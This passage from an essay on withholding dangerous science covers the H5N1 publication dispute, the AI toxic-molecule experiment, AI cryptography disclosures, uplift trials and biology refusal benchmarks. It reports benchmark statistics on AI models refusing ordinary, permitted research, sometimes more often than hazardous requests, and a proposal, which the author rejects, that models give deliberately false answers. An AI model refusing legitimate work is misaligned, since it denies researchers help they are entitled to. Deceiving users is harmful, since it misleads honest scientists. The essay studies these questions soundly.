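In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

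In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, asked both journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and the mutations. Health officials and researchers with a legitimate need would still receive the details. The board could not enforce the request. It weighed the benefits for vaccines and disease surveillance against the risk that somebody would repeat the work, and it leaned towards caution because a flu pandemic could kill so many people.

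On 30 March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revised manuscripts made clear that the viruses were less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed, and the board had heard more about how the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains. The plan for restricted sharing had also failed. Officials had found no quick way to choose who should receive the details, and export and public-records laws complicated the matter. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained that the meeting's organisers had chosen the speakers and agenda to produce a reversal. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

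The board's first plan combined partial disclosure with fuller access for verified users, as several AI developers now do. It failed largely because the board recommended restricted access before anyone had built a system to provide it. A developer that blocks virology questions and promises to give real virologists access later would repeat that mistake.

The reversal also shows how much such judgments depend on detail. The same experts reached the opposite conclusion about substantially the same experiments about four months later, after the researchers clarified their results. A classifier scoring a single question has far less information, and the user seldom has a chance to clarify.

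### Fouchier and the export licence

While the American board deliberated, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to *Science* in the United States would be an export of sensitive technology. A 2009 EU regulation required a licence to export certain technology from the EU, including technology for producing listed viruses. Fouchier applied under protest, and the ministry granted the licence in April 2012. His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the government's claim that it had the power to block the manuscript's export.

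The regulation exempted "basic scientific research" and information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem rejected both exemptions. The judges reasoned that Fouchier's research had a practical aim, because he wanted to find out how the virus could become airborne, and that although his methods were largely public, he had used them to produce something new. They read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation was meant to stop the spread of weapons. Their approach treats non-proliferation as the rule and research freedom as an exception, whereas Article 4 of the ICESCR requires the state to justify limiting that freedom.

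In July 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set the judgment aside. It held that Erasmus had nothing left to contest because it had received the licence it asked for. The court did not answer the main question, so virologists with similar papers still couldn't know whether the law required a licence. The EU replaced the regulation in 2021 but kept both exemptions.

The licence requirement at least rested on a published law, which a company's refusal does not. But if a practical aim is enough to lose the exemption, few useful questions to an AI model would keep it, since a microbiologist who asks why her cell cultures are dying has a practical aim. The regulation also covers electronic transmission, so a European developer whose model explained Fouchier's unpublished methods to a user in Brazil would arguably be exporting technology. The ministry could spend several weeks examining one manuscript,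 but no ministry could license millions of answers that way. To control them, a state would have to license the model or leave the decisions to its developer.

### The toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to search for new drugs. In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory that works on defence against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how such technology could be misused. The company's software normally steers away from toxic molecules. As an experiment, its scientists made the software look for toxic molecules instead, and it proposed 40,000 in less than six hours. The scientists made none of these molecules, which included the nerve agent VX and new ones that the model predicted would be more toxic.

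Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues described the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 but withheld the list of molecules and some technical details. No law, board or court required them to. They stated no formal test for deciding what to withhold, but they wanted to warn other drug researchers and could do so without publishing the list. The paper drew wide attention, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used it to make a weapon.

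The omissions may have achieved little. To turn a predicted toxin into a weapon, a chemist would first have to find a way to make it, and the prediction might be wrong. The scientists also published the fact that the experiment worked, and a skilled person with similar software could then repeat it. In Bostrom's terms, they withheld a data hazard but released an idea hazard. This was probably a reasonable choice, because most drug researchers had not thought about the problem and could now take precautions.

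The scientists also proposed that developers offer such models through a controlled interface, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, so that the developers could cut off a user who misused one. The large AI companies do something close to this today. However, the scientists knew exactly what was on their list, whereas a developer that blocks a class of chemistry questions must guess what its model would have answered.

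### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

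The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". It is unclear how free they were to disclose more. In a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency. They said the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

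Nobody has published the test that the companies or the government applied, but Anthropic's earlier conduct suggests one. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company also published a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. Anthropic withheld the findings that do affect cryptography in use. This distinction is sensible, and the company could state it as a rule without revealing anything about the weaknesses.

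The government had responded before the companies spoke. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. A day later NIST (2026), which sets civilian standards, urged all organisations to do the same. Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the agency's chief technology officer said questions about why the details were secret were "for NSA".

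The secrecy caused problems within days. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how outsiders tried to guess which algorithms had failed. The head of Cloudflare, a large internet company, advised people to assume that both main families of web encryption were affected, while a former NSA official said that people were reading too much into the warnings. The price of Bitcoin plunged. Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, fears that organisations will rush their upgrades and break important systems.

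Still, the case for withholding the methods is stronger here than in most earlier disputes. The remedy is the same whatever the weakness is, so a bank can switch to post-quantum encryption without learning how the attack works. A virologist usually has no substitute for the details of an experiment. The argument is much weaker for hiding the names of the algorithms, because an engineer who knew them could replace the weakest systems first. But naming them would also tell attackers where to look, and an outsider can't judge how much that would help them.

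Soghoian argues that the secrecy won't last, telling Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the anonymous sources noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, while the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. If those estimates are right, a foreign laboratory could find the same weaknesses before Anthropic and OpenAI finish upgrading their systems in the first half of 2027. A delay of a few months would still help anyone who used it to upgrade. That is a reason to hide an attack for a limited period, but not to stop the research, which could reveal further weaknesses while there is time to repair them.

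The proposed clearances would revive a problem from 1979, when Morland and his editors could not attend the closed hearings about their own article. They had refused clearances because these would have restricted what they could write. Their lawyers attended but could not tell them what was said. Some foreign cryptographers at AI companies could now lose access to their own work if the government classifies it.

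The companies are also strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They are therefore withholding help with other people's discoveries as well as a discovery of their own. Withholding help is harder to reconcile with their own account of the field, in which a system earns trust by surviving repeated attempts to break it. An independent cryptographer attempting this now needs either a less restricted model or special permission.

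### Publishing, answering and deciding at scale

Stopping publication silences a willing speaker and deprives every potential reader. A chatbot's refusal affects one user, who may still do the research, ask someone else and publish the result. A single refusal therefore interferes much less than the injunction against Morland did, and a developer should not have to meet Warren's test each time its model declines a question. If the leading developers all refused the same questions, though, the combined effect could be greater than suppressing one paper.

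Papers and model answers also carry different risks. A paper gives defenders and attackers the same information, and a court can read it before ruling on it. A model's answer may reach only the person who asked, and the model may tailor it to that person's skills and then help with whatever goes wrong. One dangerous answer can therefore be more useful to an attacker than a paper and give defenders no warning that the danger exists.

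The decisions also differ in what the decision-maker examined and what an affected person could do about the result.

| Decision | What the decision-maker examined | Reasons given | Route to a different result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb injunction | One article | A published opinion | Appeal |
| Encryption licence | One program and its description | A ruling under the export rules | A lawsuit |
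| Request to redact the bird flu papers | Two papers | A published explanation | Revised papers and a second vote |
| Dutch export licence | One paper | A decision under EU rules | Objection, then the courts |
| Toxic molecules | The scientists' own results | A short explanation in the paper | The scientists' own discretion |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Findings from two companies | A general statement | None announced |
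| Routine AI refusal | One question or conversation, within seconds | Often a standard message | Rephrasing, another model or verified access |

No company could give every blocked question the attention that the biosecurity board gave two papers. But a developer's staff make a decision like the board's when they choose which topics to block and how readily. They could publish their reasons, consult outside scientists and review the choice on a fixed date. They could also have people check a sample of blocked questions, and set a deadline for deciding appeals.

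An automated filter repeats the same mistake across many requests, but its mistakes are also easier to count and correct. When Anthropic loosened its biology filter in August, the change applied to a whole class of questions, whereas Bernstein spent years in court over one encryption program.

These six cases cannot show how often withholding works, because people remember them for the objections they drew, and research that stays secret leaves little evidence to study. In 1950, for example, *Scientific American* burned 3,000 copies of an issue after the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article about the hydrogen bomb. The magazine complied, so no court considered whether the objection was justified. Nearly all the disputes took place in the United States or the Netherlands, and none of the three that reached court ended with a final ruling on its main question.

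The absence of known attacks using the published papers is only weak evidence that publication was safe. Few people would try to build a hydrogen bomb or a pandemic virus, and those who did would hide it. No one in these disputes compared people who had the information with similar people who lacked it, so Warren had to guess how much sooner a country could build a bomb with Morland's article, and the biosecurity board had to guess how much the mutations would help an attacker.

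## Trials of how much AI helps people do dangerous work

Those disputes lacked a comparison between people working with and without AI. In an uplift trial, researchers give people of similar skill the same task and let only some of them use an AI model.

### How an uplift trial works

The researchers randomly assign who gets the AI model. If volunteers could choose, the most motivated might pick the model and then do well for reasons unrelated to it. Random assignment spreads motivation, talent and experience roughly evenly between the groups, along with traits nobody thought to measure, though very small groups can still end up unbalanced.

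The control group can use the internet but not the model. An attacker would have a search engine anyway, so comparing against a group with no help would count everything a search could find as help from the model.

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a harmless task that needs similar skills, such as producing a virus that does not cause disease. Someone must then judge how well success at this task predicts success at the dangerous one, and the trial itself cannot test that judgment.

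Some trials test written work, such as a plan or the answer to a hard question. Others put people in a "wet lab", where they handle cells and chemicals. Laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and struggle to put into words. An experienced biologist can often see that a dish of cells is unhealthy without being able to explain exactly how they can tell.

### Novices in the laboratory

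In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This score did not show whether a beginner could use such a model to do the work, as a co-author of the largest laboratory trial so far explains in a piece for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with beginners in a real laboratory. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model behind a chatbot.) The research group Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and half from biological subjects. None had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group, and both groups worked for 39 four-hour sessions over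 eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three model the core of "reverse genetics", which means making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells.

Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to work out what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant materials. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

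Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a lead that large about 6% of the time, which is just above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance.

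Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the lead in growing cells was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. This evidence is weaker than it looks because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other, so excluding them can undo the balance that randomization created.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean no effect

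Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few for the trial to detect anything but a very large effect. The team had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the completion rates actually observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant nine or ten finishers in the AI group.

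In a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein fragment. Some used an AI model and others had only the internet. The AI users seemed to do slightly better, but with only ten people, one gifted participant could account for the difference. The pilot was useful mainly as practice in running such a study.

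To get more out of its data, Active Site's team combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. For a hypothetical "typical" task of this kind, the team estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32. The team chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so its results deserve less confidence than those of an analysis chosen in advance.

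The invented example of a million biology questions used this estimate's 1.4-fold uplift to arrive at 400 expected deaths. The top of the interval would give 1,620 deaths. At the bottom, the model would mislead the attacker and save 260 lives. The best laboratory evidence available therefore can't establish whether the model would increase or reduce deaths, although a modest increase is the most likely reading.

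The results on partial progress point in the same direction. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for all but one step, more people in the AI group got that far. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. This matters because an attacker has no eight-week deadline, and someone who gets further may eventually finish, though they may also never get past the step where most people fail.

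Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that its result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is a fair reading for the average beginner using mid-2025 models, but it doesn't extend to the most able beginner, the one a security service would worry about.

### What held the novices back

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, and some of the trial's evidence supports it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because watching someone perform a technique makes it easier to copy. The AI group became less convinced between weeks two and eight that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells.

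But the models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and then join them by hand. The original analysis credited 56 people with the right choice because the materials they requested included the right pieces. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made joining the pieces look like the main obstacle.

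The notebooks were evidence against that. Only 29 people had used the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt. Twelve of them succeeded, or 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original count. Choosing the pieces takes no manual skill, so a better model could have helped with it. But 41% probably overestimates how well everyone would have done with good advice, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, but they tested only the newer models' advice and did not run a new trial with beginners.

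Others at SecureBio, the biosecurity group where part of this reanalysis took place, think the whole tacit knowledge barrier is overrated. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) write in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers very different skills. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in a few weeks without supervision, whereas diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills.

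The trial supports the first part of this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, far more than the researchers had expected. It gives less support to the idea that basic skills add up to a working procedure, because 144 of the 153 participants never completed the core tasks, even with a stocked laboratory and harmless materials. An attacker would first have to find a laboratory, but could study at night and ask friends for help, both of which the trial forbade.

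Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had concluded from examples of model output that the models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The trial is a reason not to infer from a model's good guidance that its users would succeed.

Automation could eventually make hands-on laboratory skill matter less. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and operate the instruments. People built it, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, with no living cells. Turner notes that AutoDNA does not show that a novice could do dangerous biology. If such laboratories become common, though, their owners could check who is ordering what without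 requiring any model to refuse a question.

### Novices at a computer

The results are very different when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight sets of tests. They randomly assigned the 47 with technical backgrounds to work with or without AI on longer tasks, many of which involved programming. The other ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without AI from one problem to the next. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

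AI multiplied novices' odds of answering correctly by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. On a test of practical virology problems, the AI group scored 27.7% and the internet group 5.1%.

Novices using AI outscored human experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so a specialist with a whole afternoon, or with the same models, might well have beaten the novices. The comparison shows that a beginner with AI can now produce answers that used to require a specialist. But beginners may not be able to tell which of those answers are wrong, since participants who said they were completely certain were right less than half the time.

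The exception was a long virology task on which the internet group did slightly better, 58.2% against 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start, and they suspect that this removed the need to find the right source, the part of the work where AI helps most. This is only one result, and an omission from the instructions makes it harder to interpret, but it fits Miller and Selgelid's argument that scattered publications are less dangerous than a guide to them.

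On most tests, the models scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, for example, the best model scored 49.2%, while the assisted novices scored 25.3%. So people will probably get more out of the same models as they learn when to trust them.

The most alarming figure, on safeguards, is that 89.6% of the AI users "reported little difficulty" in getting dual-use information, according to the summary. The body of the paper makes a weaker claim, that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in what they wrote. Some of them may have met a refusal without mentioning it, then moved on or switched to another of the models on offer. The models also date from 2025. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on specialist biology software. Those from companies that keep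 their models on their own servers frequently refused, particularly when a task involved viral proteins.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a plausible but false answer may deter misuse better than a refusal, since a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. Their trial compared AI with no AI, not refusals with false answers, so it can't support this. Giving false answers would also be a bad policy for everyone else. A virologist who would have found another source after a refusal may instead build an experiment on a deliberate error.

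The two trials are consistent with each other. One found an uplift of 3.5 and the other about 1.4, probably because they set different tasks. A test question is finished once someone answers it correctly, but laboratory work continues after that, and each later step can fail. Progress in AI between the trials can't explain the gap, because they used many of the same models.

### What developers have tested on experts

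In one of the first well-known studies, in 2024, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to do tasks involved in creating a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. With GPT-4, the experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Another early study, by the American research organisation RAND, compared attack plans written with and without the models of the time and found no significant difference in how workable they were. People cited both studies for years as evidence that AI adds little. They are good evidence about GPT-4 and other models of that time, but a serious attacker today would use a newer model.

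In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with a trial on human participants. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The beginners in Active Site's laboratory used the same model, without the classifiers, and mostly failed.

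Anthropic has since reported larger exercises in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The cards for Claude Mythos Preview and the more capable Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, describe five.

| Model and participants | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 12 biologists with doctorates | Write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA | 6 biologists with only the internet; groups using older models | Better than the internet group; 4.3 critical errors on average |
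| Mythos Preview, 10 biologists with doctorates | Plan a biological catastrophe | Experts' grades for earlier models | No plan both owed much to the model and seemed likely to succeed |
| Mythos 5, 7 chemists with doctorates | Plan a new chemical agent | 3 chemists with only the internet | "Significant uplift", with no statistic |
| Mythos 5, five teams of three | Plan a biological catastrophe | No control group described | Every plan had critical gaps |
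| Mythos 5, six biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Protect rice from an engineered disease | Specialists against generalists, all using AI | Two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team |

The virus protocol trial is the best designed of these. Graders looked for 18 errors that would each make the procedure fail, and Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 would be a notable result. Nobody using Mythos Preview wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt contained two of these errors. Anthropic still gave the model the safeguards it uses for known weapons, because it considered all the evidence, including experts' opinions and automated tests, and not only this trial.

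The groups are also very small, with ten people in each, so differences between them could be due to chance. People using Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6 critical errors on average, compared with 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been worse at this, but the Opus 4.5 group also had four days to use its 16 hours, while the Opus 4.6 group had only three.

The rice exercise had a benign purpose, but it gave Anthropic its strongest sign of help with new weapons. Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and each team of two produced its plan in 16 hours. Anthropic concluded that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The exercise had three teams on each side and none working without AI, so the result is more a striking anecdote than a measurement. It is also evidence of how much AI can help honest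 researchers. If a filter takes away help that saves an expert three months, it burdens science much more than you would infer from the laboratory trial of beginners.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a newer exercise from Anthropic's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Most participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model, but the Active Site trial shows that people's impressions of AI can differ widely from their results. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agrees that the model falls short of the threshold for new weapons, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed it. That complaint seems right, because outsiders cannot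 easily challenge a threshold that staff interpret after seeing the results.

All these exercises happened on paper. There appears to be no public controlled trial of how much AI helps trained biologists in a laboratory. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, because trained biologists could recognise a bad suggestion and already know how to carry out a good one. No one seems to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with models from 2026 either. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues were still writing about what future trials could find.

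### Chemistry, computer security and tests without people

The chemistry evidence is thin because only seven chemists used Mythos 5 and three worked without it. A trial that small can detect a very large difference but can't show much about its size. Anthropic reports that the plans looked plausible on paper but ran into problems of physics and scale that the model could not solve. The model made arithmetic mistakes, wrote incorrect molecular formulas, and presented invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones. It was more helpful to users who knew more chemistry. The beginners in the DNA task also got bad advice, but a chemist is much better able to catch such errors.

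In computer security, developers mostly publish capability tests, in which the model attempts the task itself. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported the strongest overall hacking ability of any model the company had released. The tests included finding and exploiting flaws in real software such as the Firefox browser. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported similar or better scores but "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities".

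Testing what a model can do alone is more informative in computer security than in biology. A program that exploits a flaw in a test system would often work against the same software elsewhere, and no one has to do laboratory work. Because the human contributes less, a beginner may gain nearly all of the model's own ability. Trials with human participants would therefore be less urgent in computer security, but they would still be worth running, because test systems seldom have defenders who notice an intruder, and because an expert's gain could be quite different from a beginner's.

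In biology, capability tests mainly show what to study next. Lee and colleagues tested seven models, which were good at naming the right specialist software for a given function, with many scoring around 80%. The models did worse when they had to work out which function a realistic project needed. They could run two of the programs, but not reliably, often because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological detail didn't consistently help. Nobody in the study tried to use the output, so the results are evidence about whether the software is becoming easier for non-specialists to use, not whether they can make anything with it.

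### Whether novices or experts matter more

One view is that beginners matter most because there are so many of them. Very few people have the training to make a biological weapon, and most of those have careers and colleagues that make them unlikely to try. If a model made it possible for someone with an undergraduate's training, far more people could try. The developers' lower thresholds reflect this worry.

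The rival view is that experts are already close to being able to do harm, so a little help could be enough. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview supports this view, reporting that experts could put together largely feasible scenarios while the biologists without weapons expertise could not, even with the model. By June, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-funded expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success" with new biological weapons, though it judged the model could not yet replace a world-class specialist.

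Both sides can cite the trials, partly because a ratio doesn't show the starting chance of success. Suppose a model triples the chance for 1,000 untrained people who each started at one in 10,000. That adds 0.2 expected successes. If the model multiplies the chance by only 1.4 for ten trained people who each started at 10%, it adds 0.4. These figures are invented. Trials can estimate the multipliers but not how many people of each kind want to cause a catastrophe, and a different guess about those numbers could reverse the result.

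The evidence conflicts on whether AI helps experts or beginners more. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that people may not notice mistakes outside their own field, which very likely explains part of that impression. In OpenAI's old study, experts gained more than students, and the chemistry exercise with Mythos 5 suggests the same. Laboratory trials don't allow the comparison because only beginners have taken part.

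What a developer should do depends partly on whether the danger comes mainly from beginners or from experts. If it comes mainly from beginners, verified access is close to ideal, because it gives answers to trained researchers and withholds them from people who couldn't do the work without the model. If it comes mainly from experts, a doctorate and a university address are weak reassurance, and developers would have to check a person's purpose and supervision. Blocking experts also harms science the most. On the present evidence, concern about beginners justifies filtering detailed help with weapons, while concern about experts is a reason to supervise the most capable models more closely and, more urgently, to run a proper laboratory trial.

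### From a trial result to a refusal

Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on words that no trial defines. Anthropic asks whether a model would "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and the Active Site participants came close to fitting that description. Statistics cannot settle whether a probable 1.4-fold gain on a typical task meets that standard, because "significantly" here refers to how much the help matters, not whether chance could explain it. Trial results are also hard to compare with some thresholds, because those thresholds use the tools of 2021 or 2023 as their baseline, while a trial's control group uses today's internet.

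Trials can still rule out extreme claims. The chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary undergraduates into competent virologists in two months. But AI does give beginners more than a search engine does, since Zhang and colleagues found a large gain on written problems. This evidence gives developers a basis beyond speculation for restricting detailed help, but it is not nearly strong enough to justify blocking a whole field.

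The results also go out of date quickly. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025 and its paper appeared the following February, by which time Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had moved on to newer models. A finding that AI gives little help is out of date within months, since the next model may do better. Evidence of a lot of help lasts longer, because the model doesn't become less useful. But once an equally good open-weight model is available to everybody, the control group should have it too, and the uplift from any one company's model shrinks. A restriction that relies on a trial should therefore have a review date.

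An attacker has to choose a weapon, obtain materials, make the weapon, and release it without being caught. A trial covers one or two of these stages, so the uplift it measures does not give a probability of deaths. Suppose there are five stages and AI multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4. The overall chance then rises more than fivefold. If AI helps with only one stage, the overall chance rises by a factor of 1.4, and if another stage is practically impossible for the attacker, it stays close to zero. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the Active Site trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

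These trials measure how much a model helps people, but not how much a refusal hinders them. Measuring that would require at least four groups: one with only the internet, one with an unfiltered commercial model, one with the same model behind its usual filters, and one with the best open-weight model. If people with the filtered model did as well as those with the unfiltered one, the filters would achieve little. If the open-weight group also matched the unfiltered group, blocking the commercial model would mostly inconvenience honest users. No trial so far has included all four groups, so the case for any particular refusal still depends on separate tests of which questions the filters stop.

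## Tests of whether models refuse the right questions

A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers give to many models to measure how often each one refuses to answer. The set must include harmless questions as well as dangerous ones, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Three teams published such tests for biology between May and July 2026, and they reached very different conclusions about how often models refuse to help with legitimate work.

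### Three sets of biology questions

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tests 52 models from ten developers on 542 questions. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions by hand and sorted them into three risk sets. The most dangerous set has 249 questions on subjects such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens. A model should refuse these for practically everyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research, such as general methods of engineering viruses, and a model should answer them for verified scientists but not for the public. The remaining 144 are harmless, though many come close to a dangerous subject, and a model should answer all of them.

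Each model received every question ten times. Unless the developer's filter had already blocked the reply, three other models voted on whether it contained what the user had asked for. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The lowest score was 76.3%, which SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* rounds to 75%. SecureBio calls over-refusal a "minority failure mode". On the other two sets of questions combined, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both the highest refusal rate on dangerous questions and the lowest answer rate on harmless ones. Even the strictest models were weak on one high-risk theme, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it.

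*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower subject, designing proteins by computer. Its 141 prompts form 47 groups of three. Each group applies the same task to three targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Refusal rates across the nineteen models tested ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. On human proteins, where there is no obvious reason to refuse, Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%.

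In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that can open files and run software to finish a longer task. They took 61 routine tasks from published research and invented 46 that conceal a hazard. One routine task is to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. One concealed hazard is a request to produce a protein that only the attached data file reveals to be toxic. Across 16 pairings of a model with agent software, refusal rates were 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Nearly every pairing refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

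### Youden's J and the rarity of dangerous questions

Weidener and colleagues compare models with a score that the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests:

**J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused**

A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses either everything or nothing scores 0, and one that refuses harmless prompts more often than dangerous ones scores below 0. Nearly all the agents in BioSecBench-Refusal would score below 0 by this measure.

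Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous questions and 20% of harmless ones, so that J is 0.70. If only 10 questions in a million are dangerous, the model refuses 9 of them along with about 200,000 harmless ones, or roughly 22,000 harmless questions for each dangerous one.

Another model might refuse 72% of dangerous questions and 2% of benign ones. Its J is also 0.70, yet it blocks only about 2,800 harmless questions for each dangerous one. Per million questions, the stricter model would block 1.8 more dangerous ones and 180,000 more harmless ones. J cannot show whether that is worthwhile, because it weights both error rates equally and leaves out how much harm a dangerous answer could do, which the expected-harm calculation was meant to include.

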